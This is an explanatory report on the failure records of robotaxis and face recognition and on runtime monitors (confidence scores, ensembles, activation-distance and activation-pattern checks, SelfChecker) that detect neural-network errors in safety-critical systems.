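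The type of attack could explain part of the difference. An attack that pushes activations far outside their usual range should leave a clearer trace than one that changes the image just enough to alter the answer. The network also matters. In 2022, Liu and colleagues ran three networks on black, white and random images. Random pixels, which are about as abnormal as an input can be, made PINet's timing much more variable but made no significant difference to YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN. Cache misses may be more sensitive than total time, but an alteration too small for a person to notice is also a much weaker signal than random pixels.

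The baseline is a more serious problem for a car. Rain changed the running time of both networks in the 2022 tests, so a detector with a baseline of dry scenes might flag every rainy scene as an attack. To reveal this problem, a test has to include images with harmless changes, such as rain, blur or ordinary camera noise, as well as attacked and clean ones. The tester also has to run the attacked and clean images under the same conditions, or the detector may only be detecting differences in what else the computer was running.

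The same change to a network can have opposite effects on performance counters on different hardware. Liu and colleagues counted processor events for PINet with and without its final processing step. The step raised the number of switches between tasks by 6% on an Nvidia Jetson board but lowered it by 69% on an Intel machine without a graphics processor. A baseline may therefore not carry over from one machine to another, or from one build to the next, since a recompiled network may use different kernels.

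Random noise in the counts could produce opposite results even with the same attack and the same chip. Suppose an attack raises cache misses by 1%, while repeated runs on a single image vary with a standard deviation of 5%. If the counts follow a normal distribution and other differences between images are negligible, then

AUROC = Φ(1 ÷ (5 × √2)) ≈ 0.56

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is barely better than guessing. If the tester runs every image 100 times and averages the counts, the standard deviation falls to 0.5% and the AUROC rises to 0.92. One laboratory could therefore report a strong detector and another no pattern at all, and a moving car, which has time for only one run per frame, would be in the position of the second.

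Hardware alone probably doesn't explain the conflict, because AdvHunter relies on ordinary, noisy processor counters. To settle it, a tester would have to run the same attacks on the same compiled network on several machines, running each image once. The normal inputs would have to include rain and other harmless changes, and the tester would have to publish the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate.

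## Records from systems in use: robotaxis and face recognition

Robotaxis and face-recognition systems have been in public use for years, and regulators, insurers and journalists have documented some of their failures. From the more detailed accounts, readers can tell whether a failure came from a recognition error, a bad decision later in the software, or a person's mistake. A monitor that checks a network for recognition errors can help only with the first of these.

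### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the 2019 final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and its lidar a moment later. Over the next few seconds the software reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians away from a crossing.

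The changes did more harm than any single wrong label, because each time the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It repeatedly treated Herzberg as stationary or as moving along the next lane, although she was walking towards the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless emergency stops. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

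At about 43 miles an hour, the car needed some 26 metres to stop under hard braking, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds. The sensors had therefore detected the object early enough for the software to stop the car. The classification, the prediction based on it and the braking rule failed. A monitor could have raised an alarm about an object whose class kept changing, but Uber could also have solved that part of the problem by keeping the object's position history. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

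### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers, is the main peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a driver, through January 2025. The crash data come from reports that companies must file under a federal order, and the mileage comes from Waymo. The human benchmark is based on police crash records and state traffic figures for the same places and types of vehicle and road.

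Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of all three outcomes: crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, which were 96% rarer (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common, though there could be too few crashes of a rare type to detect a small increase.

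The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made an independent comparison. Its main difficulty was that robotaxi companies have to report many minor crashes that ordinary drivers never mention to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. An airbag deployment counted, for example, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 passed this test. Waymo's cars had 64 of them in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles, and their rate was 68% below that of human drivers. The two rates are therefore

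Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 million miles ≈ 1.3 per million miles

human drivers: 1.3 ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 4 per million miles

Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance. Chance variation in Waymo's count of 64 puts the true reduction between 59% and 75%, if the human rate and the researchers' judgements are right. For errors in those judgements to remove the difference, another 136 of Waymo's driverless crashes would have to count. The human figure is probably too low, if anything, because many drivers don't report crashes that they should.

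The average combines cities with very different results. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. A car that often braked because of false alarms should be hit from behind more often, and there is no sign of that here.

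Waymo has since published figures for 220 million miles, up to March 2026. EVwire reports the company's claim that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, a difference of 45 crashes. These figures imply about 48 such crashes for human drivers and about 3 for Waymo's cars. The choice of benchmark matters, because the human rates Waymo uses range from 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco. Even at the Phoenix rate, human drivers would have had 22 serious crashes over that distance.

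This is strong evidence that a car that relies on neural networks can be safer than the average human driver. The crash rate also depends on overlapping sensors, detailed maps, cautious driving, remote staff and the choice of where and when to operate, so the networks may still err often. Waymo's onboard validation layer may have prevented some crashes, so the results do not show that a car can do without runtime monitoring.

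A crash is also not, by itself, evidence of a recognition error. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had been travelling at 17 miles an hour and, according to the NTSB, braked before the collision. The child reported minor injuries. A car braking hard from that speed stops in about 4 metres. Whether the software reacted late depends on how far away the child was when they first came into view.

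### School buses and the limits of a software fix

Recalls sometimes reveal dangerous behaviour that has not yet led to a crash, which crash rates cannot show. In a US recall, a manufacturer reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and explains how it will correct the defect. For a robotaxi, the correction is usually new software, and the defect may be in a neural network, a hand-written rule or a map.

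| Behaviour | Year | Vehicles | Fault according to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo drives past a stopped school bus | 2025 | 3,067 | Changed predictions led to a wrong decision to proceed |
| Waymo drives into flood water | 2026 | 3,791 | None stated, but the software had detected the water |
| Waymo enters freeway construction zones | 2026 | 3,871 | Failure to recognise the zone, wrong priorities, or both |
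| Avride moves into an occupied lane | 2026 | 223 | Inaccurate manoeuvres made with high confidence |

Waymo left the cause box on NHTSA's form empty in all three reports, so its entries in the table come from its descriptions of the defect and the events.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the school-bus defect in Waymo's robotaxis in unusual detail. US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and the Waymos did slow down or stop. They also had an older feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting Waymo as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing.

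The software had recognised the bus, so a monitor for unfamiliar images would probably not have raised an alarm. The older feature had not caused this problem before the change in prediction. To catch the problem in advance, Waymo would have had to test the older feature and the changed prediction together, with a bus that stayed stopped for a long time. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing an increase in such events across the fleet. They updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

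CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that by 5 December, Austin's school district had counted 20 illegal passes and Atlanta's had counted six. Austin's district said the 20th citation came after Waymo had announced the fix.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car's software sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The software had stopped the car and requested help, roughly as a good runtime check should, but the agent gave the wrong answer. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause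 in this preliminary account.

The five other vehicles that passed that bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, so human drivers evidently break this law too. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often they do so before it decided on the recall, but the recall report contains no figures. Nobody can calculate whether the robotaxis were worse without knowing how many stopped buses Waymos and human drivers each encounter. The Waymo failures differ from human ones because a single update can give a whole fleet the same fault.

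Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further illegal pass in Austin on 25 March. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began examining on 6 November 2026 whether the 2025 fix had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents it lists happened after the date when Waymo said all the cars had the new software. NHTSA has not yet established their causes. If most of the incidents resemble the January case, the software fix may have worked as intended and the weakness may lie in remote assistance. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use remote staff.

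Waymo responded that its cars behave much better around school buses and have received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and illegally passing a school bus does not always lead to a citation. For example, the first event that Waymo traced to the defect, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation.

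### Flood water and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove on. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood washed the car into a creek, and that flood water had stranded another empty Waymo in the city earlier that month.

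The software's perception had worked at least in part. Waymo does not explain whether the software underestimated the depth, which would be a perception error, or treated slow driving as safe enough, which would be a planning error. The company says the defect affects only faster roads, where a stationary car is also a danger. That may be why the software slowed down instead of stopping, but this is a guess.

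Waymo's first response, on the same day, was to bar its cars from places and times with a high risk of flooding on fast roads. It did this without changing the networks, using weather controls and changes to its maps. These restrictions narrowed the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is supposed to drive. A permanent remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. The recall covers vehicles dating back to March 2022, but Waymo began service in San Antonio only in February 2026. A weakness can thus remain in a fleet for years before the company starts service somewhere with different weather.

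Waymo names a recognition failure in only one of its three recalls, the one concerning construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo says these cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both.

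Seven cars made much the same mistake on one day because they ran the same software and met similar conditions. Such mistakes are not independent, just as errors on successive frames from one camera are not. The shared software also made the repair quick. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing an update on 16 June and had it on every driverless car by 29 June. Part of the update is a modest runtime safeguard that slows the car when the software detects a possible construction zone, using a signal the car already computes.

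### Avride and Tesla

Avride operates robotaxis in Dallas, where it carries Uber passengers, and tests cars in Austin. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes an investigation, opened on 6 May 2026, into 16 Avride crashes, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. The regulator's staff watched videos of every crash and saw cars change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. An employee sat in the driver's seat each time and did not prevent the crash.

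NHTSA suspected "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which describes the driving but does not identify a faulty component. A car that hits a stationary object may have failed to detect it, misjudged its width or planned a path too close to it, and the videos alone do not show which happened.

Avride's August recall covers only the lane changes. Avride explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the system could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". It does not say what computed the confidence or whether a neural network was responsible. If the phrase refers to a confidence score inside the driving software, a monitor that relied on that score would not have raised an alarm during these maneuvers.

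Avride responded with new software that limits the planner by restricting which lanes the car may move into and blocking a lane change if it identifies a possible conflict with other traffic. This kind of check doesn't need access to the network's activations, but the other vehicle must appear in the object list. Avride also added a collision warning, because the sudden manoeuvres had left the employee at the wheel too little time to react. The company says its incidents per mile have steadily declined, according to The Machine Record, but outsiders would need its mileage to check this.

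Even less is known about Tesla. Its robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of a crash as confidential business information, and Tesla did so with its early robotaxi reports. The public could see that a crash had happened and how severe it was, but not what the car had done. Counts of Tesla's crashes are therefore almost useless for judging its networks, because a reader cannot tell a Tesla that hit a parked car from one that was hit while waiting at a red light.

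### Wrong alerts in live face recognition

Police in Western Australia ran a trial of live face recognition, in which software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The system made more than 905,000 scans and gave 209 alerts, of which 8 were wrong:

wrong alerts as a share of scans: 8 ÷ 905,000 = 0.0009%

wrong alerts as a share of alerts: 8 ÷ 209 = 3.8%

Each scan of a passer-by had about a 1 in 113,000 chance of causing a wrong alert, but about 1 in 26 alerts (4%) led officers to the wrong person. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the second figure. Because it is based on only 8 errors, the true share could be between about 2% and 7%.

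That share depends on the crowd as well as the software. If a tenth as many people on the watchlist had walked past, the system would have given about 20 correct alerts and the same 8 wrong ones, so 29% of its alerts would have been wrong. Longer watchlists also produce more wrong alerts. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the London Metropolitan Police's system in 2023 and found that about one passer-by in 6,000 would cause a wrong alert with a watchlist of 10,000 people, compared with about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000.

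Neither Australian percentage measures how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. Measuring that requires knowing who is in the crowd, so the British laboratory added volunteers to the watchlist and had them walk past the cameras. At the recommended setting, the system recognised 89% of them. If a police force publishes only its alerts, readers can't work out how many people the system missed.

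Results from police face recognition have improved greatly since the first trials. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six operations by the Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019 and could confirm only 8 of 42 alerts as correct. In the year to September 2025, the same force counted 10 false alerts out of about 2,000. The police made the later count themselves, but the difference is too large for self-reporting to explain much of it.

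### How a search result becomes an arrest

Wrongful arrests have mostly followed a different use of the technology, in which police search a database for a face from a crime scene. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched for his face using a dim, grainy image from the shop's security video. The ninth candidate in the results was an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft.

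A Detroit detective then put Williams's photograph among those of five other men and showed them to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and the police obtained a warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

A search without a threshold always returns candidates, so the software had not malfunctioned in any simple sense. At a false match rate of one in a million, about ten people in a database of 10 million strangers would match. The contractor's choice added little evidence, because the search had already selected somebody who resembled the thief, and the contractor compared the photographs with the same video. The police had treated two judgements about one poor picture as independent.

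In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and changed its rules. Its officers may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They first need independent evidence linking the person to the crime.

The *Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by January 2025. Its reporters found that officers could have cleared most of those arrested with ordinary police work, such as checking an alibi, comparing tattoos or following up fingerprints and DNA. More cases have come to light since, including the 2025 arrest in New York of a man about eight inches taller than the suspect the victim had described. The true number is unknown, because police do not always tell defendants that a face search led to them.

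A runtime monitor could have rejected the Detroit image as too poor to search, but it could not have supplied the missing evidence. A clearer image of a stranger who resembles the thief would still have passed the quality check.

### Failures and fraud at identity checks

Authentication, in which a system checks the identity a person claims, produces much less public evidence than policing, and phones produce almost none. Apple's Face ID compares faces on the phone and does not send the face data to Apple. If the owner's sister unlocks the phone, nobody counts the false match. Field data therefore cannot confirm Apple's figure of one in a million for false matches.

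More is known about remote onboarding, where a person opens an account by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested five commercial products for the US government on 3,991 volunteers in 2024. One product wrongly rejected about 10.5% of genuine applicants and treated demographic groups equally, within the margin of error. The others either performed worse overall or treated groups unequally. The study was not a record of a service in use, but the volunteers went through the complete process.

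The best algorithm in NIST's comparison of visa and border photographs rejects 0.14% of genuine pairs. The product's rate was 75 times as high, though the tests are not strictly comparable. An applicant can fail because of glare on the document, a blurred selfie or a mistaken suspicion of fraud. Neither better face matching nor a monitor inside the matching network would prevent these failures, but clearer instructions and a second attempt might.

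At borders, too, the recorded failures often lie outside the neural network. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that a face-recognition system for departing air passengers met its accuracy goals but missed its target of photographing 97% of them, because airline staff did not photograph everyone. In May 2024 a computer-network fault shut passport gates at airports across the United Kingdom for several hours at night, and border officers had to check travellers instead.

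A rejection can do serious harm when the fallback is slow. Many US states used the company ID.me to check the identities of people who applied for unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Applicants who failed the automatic check had to speak to an employee by video. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that the average wait for a call had at one point exceeded four hours in 14 states.

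Fraudsters can pass an identity check even when its face matcher is accurate. US prosecutors accused a New Jersey man of claiming about $2.5 million in benefits under other people's names. He allegedly put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences and then took matching selfies for ID.me. The licence and selfie showed the same person, so the network matched them correctly. The check failed because it accepted the forged licence, and monitoring the face network for errors would not have caught this.

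In a Chinese case that became public in 2021, two people bought photographs and personal details, turned the photographs into videos of faces nodding and blinking, and fed the videos into a government tax system through altered phones. Prosecutors in Shanghai said the pair used the access to issue false invoices worth 500 million yuan, about $76 million. This was an injection attack, and the matcher again received images of the right person's face.

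None of these cases gives a fraud rate. Banks and agencies can count the attacks they believe they stopped, but they learn of a successful impostor only if the victim complains or an investigator notices. The number of detected frauds can therefore fall because security has improved or because forgeries have become harder to detect.

### What the records leave out

The most basic gap in the crash records is the number of miles driven. Robotaxi companies in the United States have to report crashes, but IIHS found that only Waymo also publishes its driverless miles. The IIHS data include 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but without mileage these counts don't show which was safer. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), an NHTSA employee's presentation of the federal data, therefore makes no safety claims.

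*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The method can therefore include every company, but it does not measure crash rates. Suppose human drivers have 40 crashes at junctions and 60 elsewhere, while robotaxis have 4 and 30 over the same distance. Crashes away from junctions make up 60% of the human total and 88% of the robotaxi total, even though robotaxis have half as many of them.

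Accounts of individual crashes also often lack details. A public copy of one *NHTSA SGO crash report*, on an Avride car in Dallas, has "XXX" in place of the day and the streets. The report still shows that a pickup truck had driven through a red light, so the crash probably had nothing to do with the car's networks. But without the street names, a researcher cannot look up the junction or find its traffic cameras. Teoh and colleagues had to sort such accounts by hand, and they call the method unsustainable as fleets grow.

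Many errors are never recorded. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, because of a single media report from Atlanta. In Austin, the bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms, which film vehicles that drive past. A city without such cameras could have the same number of illegal passes and record none. The count therefore depends partly on how closely traffic is observed, so comparisons between cities can mislead.

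The data behind the published averages also end before many of the failures. The comparison by Waymo's researchers stops in January 2025 and the one by IIHS in 2024, so neither covers the software release that caused the school-bus problem. Waymo's update, which runs to March 2026, covers that release but ends before the San Antonio flood and the construction-zone events. Later data may not change the average crash and injury rates much, because the known school-bus incidents caused no collisions and the flooded cars were empty.

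Miles driven on earlier software are less informative about a new release, but a fleet of Waymo's size can detect a very bad one. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 28 million in seven weeks, roughly how long the software with the school-bus fault was in wide use. At the human benchmark rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would have about six in that time, compared with probably none at Waymo's usual rate. A release that doubled the usual rate would most likely cause one or none, so Waymo could not tell it from a good release by counting these crashes.

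## How runtime monitors work

Runtime monitors differ mainly in what they measure. They can use the network's output, its internal activations, the input image, or the agreement between several sensors or models. They can also use the chip's performance counters, though this has the problems already described.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three tasks: checking that the system is inside its operational design domain, detecting inputs unlike the training data, and detecting inputs on which the particular network will fail. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operating domain, while a rare European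 sign is inside it but may hardly appear in the training data. The network may also fail to learn a sign that does appear in the data. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs may flag the first two signs but would not be expected to flag the third. Networks also handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly, so Dario and colleagues regard unfamiliarity as only a rough proxy for error.

### Confidence scores and ensembles

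The simplest monitor uses the softmax probabilities and raises an alarm when the highest one is low:

suspicion = 1 − max(p₁, …, p_k)

The stop sign with a probability of 0.936 gets a suspicion score of 0.064. This monitor needs only the network's output and takes almost no time, but networks often give wrong answers a high probability. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, trained a classifier in which 63% of the wrong answers had a probability above 80%, so an alarm for anything below 80% would have missed all of these.

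Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 14, 11 and 10. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −ln[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k)]

Here the energy is −4.07 for the first set of scores and −14.07 for the second. Familiar inputs tend to produce large raw scores and therefore low energy, so the monitor flags inputs with high energy. Calculating the energy takes no more computation than softmax. However, the theorem by Hein and colleagues suggests that the monitor can fail very far from the training data. Raw scores can grow without limit there, so a strange input can have extremely low energy and not be flagged.

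An ensemble is a group of networks, usually trained on the same data from different random starting weights. All M of them process the image, and the software averages their probabilities to get p̄. Two formulas then separate disagreement from ordinary doubt:

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_k ln p_k)

disagreement = H(p̄) − average of H(p) over the M networks

H is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability. Suppose two networks each give "stop sign" and "yield sign" a probability of 50%. The entropy of their average prediction is 0.69 and the disagreement is zero, so the picture is probably ambiguous. If one network instead gives "stop sign" 99% and the other gives "yield sign" 99%, the average is still 50% for each sign, but the disagreement is 0.64. At least one network must be wrong, and more training data might help.

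Dropout gets a similar effect from a single network by randomly switching off some of its units in each of several runs. This reduces training and memory use but not running time. The detector YOLOv3 took 173 milliseconds per run in tests by Liu and colleagues, so five runs in a row would take almost 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 12 metres. Running five networks side by side avoids the delay but needs about five times the computing power.

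Neither method can detect a mistake that every run repeats. If the training data contained no wheelchairs, all the networks may miss a person in one. Methods that score each detection also cannot flag a missed object, because there is no detection to score.

### Distance from the training data

Instead of relying on the output, a monitor can check whether the activations look like those from training. The developers run the training images through the finished network again and record the activations h of one layer. They calculate the mean μ_c for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The suspicion score for a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

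D(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in activations that normally vary little. Take two uncorrelated activations with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that is 2 above the mean on only the first activation scores 2² ÷ 4 = 1, while an input that is 2 above the mean on only the second scores 2² ÷ 0.25 = 16, even though both are the same Euclidean distance from the mean.

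The score is fast to compute, since with 512 activations the matrix has only 262,144 entries. However, it relies on each class forming a single, roughly Gaussian (bell-curve) cloud. Stop signs by day and by night might form two separate clouds. Their mean would then fall in the gap between them, where there were no training examples, and an input there would get the lowest suspicion score.

A nearest-neighbour monitor avoids this assumption. It stores the activations from training and measures the distance from the new input's activations to the k-th closest stored set. For a face network trained on 5.2 million images, with 512 four-byte numbers per image, the stored activations would take up about 10.6 gigabytes, and a full search would need 2.7 billion multiplications for every new face. Xiao and colleagues consider these memory and computing requirements the main drawback of such monitors.

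The alternative that needs the least computation is to record only the lowest and highest value of each unit over the training data and raise an alarm if a new value falls outside that range. *OBSAN* (Chen, Yuan and Wang, 2023) builds such checks into the program that a compiler produces for the chip. At first the checks added 121.3% to the running time. Using integer arithmetic and removing checks from less important layers reduced this to 47.6%. A second version checks gradients, which show how strongly each part of the network influenced the answer. With the same kinds of optimisation, it ran 34.3% faster than the original unprotected program, probably because integer arithmetic also speeds up the network itself. A fairer baseline would be the optimised network without checks.

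All these monitors need access to the network's activations and a set of ordinary inputs for comparison. If the network produces the same activations for a poster of a person as for a real person, a monitor that uses only those activations cannot tell them apart, whatever distance formula it uses.

### Which units are on

A range check also misses unusual combinations, because each of 40 units can have a normal value even when no training image switched on that particular set of units. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) introduced a monitor for this case. It uses a layer close to the output, where units tend to respond to larger features of the image, and records 1 for each ReLU unit that is on and 0 for each that is off. After training, the developers store the patterns of all correctly classified training images, separately for each class.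 In use, the monitor checks whether the new image's pattern is among those stored for the class the network chose.

Suppose the layer has four units and the stored patterns for "stop sign" are 1100, 1101 and 0110. A new image that the network calls a stop sign gives activations of 2.1, 0, 0 and 0.7, so its pattern is 1001. This pattern is not stored, but it differs from 1101 in only one place. The number of places in which two patterns differ is called the Hamming distance. Developers can set a tolerance so that the monitor accepts any pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. The table shows the effect on this image and on another with the pattern 0011.

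| Tolerance | Patterns accepted, out of 16 | Result for 1001 | Result for 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 1 | 11 | Accepted | Alarm |
| 2 | 16 | Accepted | Accepted |

At a tolerance of 2, this monitor accepts every possible pattern, so it never raises an alarm. Real layers have far more patterns, but the tolerance must be chosen just as carefully. Cheng and colleagues raise it step by step, using labelled validation images to check how often alarms coincide with errors.

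One test used a network for handwritten digits that misclassified 1.19% of validation images. With no tolerance, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and 10.7% of those were real errors. With a tolerance of 2, it flagged 0.6%, and 31.7% of those were real errors. These figures imply that recall, the share of errors the monitor caught, fell from about 69% to about 16%, so at the higher tolerance it missed about five errors in six. For the stop-sign class of a traffic-sign network, more than half the alarms were real errors at a tolerance of 3. This is weak evidence, since the published percentages fit a count of 11 alarms on 240 images, 6 of them real errors.

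### Storage in a decision diagram

A layer with 40 units has about a trillion possible patterns, and even a small tolerance multiplies the number that the monitor has to accept. Cheng and colleagues store them in a binary decision diagram, a flow chart that tests one unit at a time and merges branches that lead to the same result. For the three patterns above, it works like this:

- If unit 1 is on, accept the pattern only if unit 2 is on and unit 3 is off. Unit 4 does not matter.
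- If unit 1 is off, accept the pattern only if units 2 and 3 are on and unit 4 is off.

The first line covers both 1100 and 1101. A lookup takes at most one test per unit, however many patterns the diagram contains. Adding a tolerance of 1 is easy because the software only has to ignore each unit in turn and combine the results. The diagrams become unmanageable beyond about 200 units, so for larger layers the developers monitor only the units that most influence the chosen class. The stop-sign monitor used a quarter of the 84 units in its layer.

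Decision diagrams can also speed up nearest-neighbour monitors. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes a monitor that stores each new input it receives in use. A decision diagram quickly picks out stored inputs that might be close enough to the new one, and an exact comparison then removes those that aren't. So far this works only if distance is measured as the largest difference in any single coordinate.

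An alarm from a pattern monitor proves only that no correctly classified training image of that class had a pattern within the tolerance. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the classification is correct, because a misclassified image can have the same pattern as a correctly classified one. The patterns also ignore the size of activations, so 0.1 and 1,000 both count as 1.

### The provably robust version

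*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that false alarms were the main difficulty in trials at a laboratory race track. Slight changes in the light could switch a unit on or off and produce a pattern not seen in training, although nothing unusual had happened. As a remedy, the software uses the mathematics of robustness proofs to calculate, for each training image, the lowest and highest value that each unit could take if every input changed by up to Δ. It stores 1 if the unit is certain to stay on, 0 if it is certain to stay off, and "either" if it could be on or off.

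In the four-unit network from Gopinath and colleagues, the input (1, −1) switches on units a and c, giving the pattern 1010. If each input varies by up to 0.1, only unit b can change, so the monitor stores both 1010 and 1110. The decision diagram covers both patterns by leaving out the test for unit b, which keeps the store from growing too large.

This guarantees that the monitor never raises an alarm for an input within Δ of a training input. On the race track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of inputs presumed normal, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. At ten frames a second, 0.125% still means 45 false alarms an hour, down from 223. Some other settings produced no false alarms but also few warnings of any kind.

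The guarantee also means that the monitor will not raise an alarm if an attacker makes an adversarial example by altering a training image by less than Δ, even if the alteration changes the network's prediction. A larger Δ reduces false alarms but lets larger adversarial alterations go undetected.

Cheng also allows several bits per unit, so the monitor can record whether an activation was low, medium or high. This keeps some of the information about activation size that on–off patterns lose.

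### Layers that vote against the output

Unlike the monitors described so far, which check for unfamiliar inputs, SelfChecker by Xiao and colleagues checks for conflict between a network's inner layers and its final answer. It builds on the finding that a network can reach the right answer in a middle layer and still give a wrong final answer.

SelfChecker first estimates how common different activations are for each class in each layer. For a single activation x, the estimate is

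f(x) = [K((x − x₁) ÷ h) + … + K((x − x_m) ÷ h)] ÷ (m × h)

where x₁ to x_m are the values for m training images of that class, K is a bell curve and h is its width. In other words, the method places a small bell curve on every training value and adds them up, so f is high where many training images had similar values. It does the same in more dimensions for a whole layer. When a new image arrives, each layer votes for the class with the highest density, and SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm if most of the votes go against the network's output.

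In one example, a network with three such layers labels a handwritten 6 as "1". The layers vote for 1, 6 and 6. Two of the three disagree with the network's label, so SelfChecker raises an alarm and gives 6 as an alternative answer. For a 3 that the network labels correctly, the layers vote for 3, 3 and 2, and SelfChecker raises no alarm.

Some layers are misleading, so the developers try every combination of layers on validation images (65,535 combinations for 16 layers) and keep the best one for each class. A second vote, with its own choice of layers, produces the alternative answer and can cancel the alarm. These alternatives are not good enough to replace the network. Using them raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points on tasks with ten classes and lowered it by about 0.65 points on a task with a hundred.

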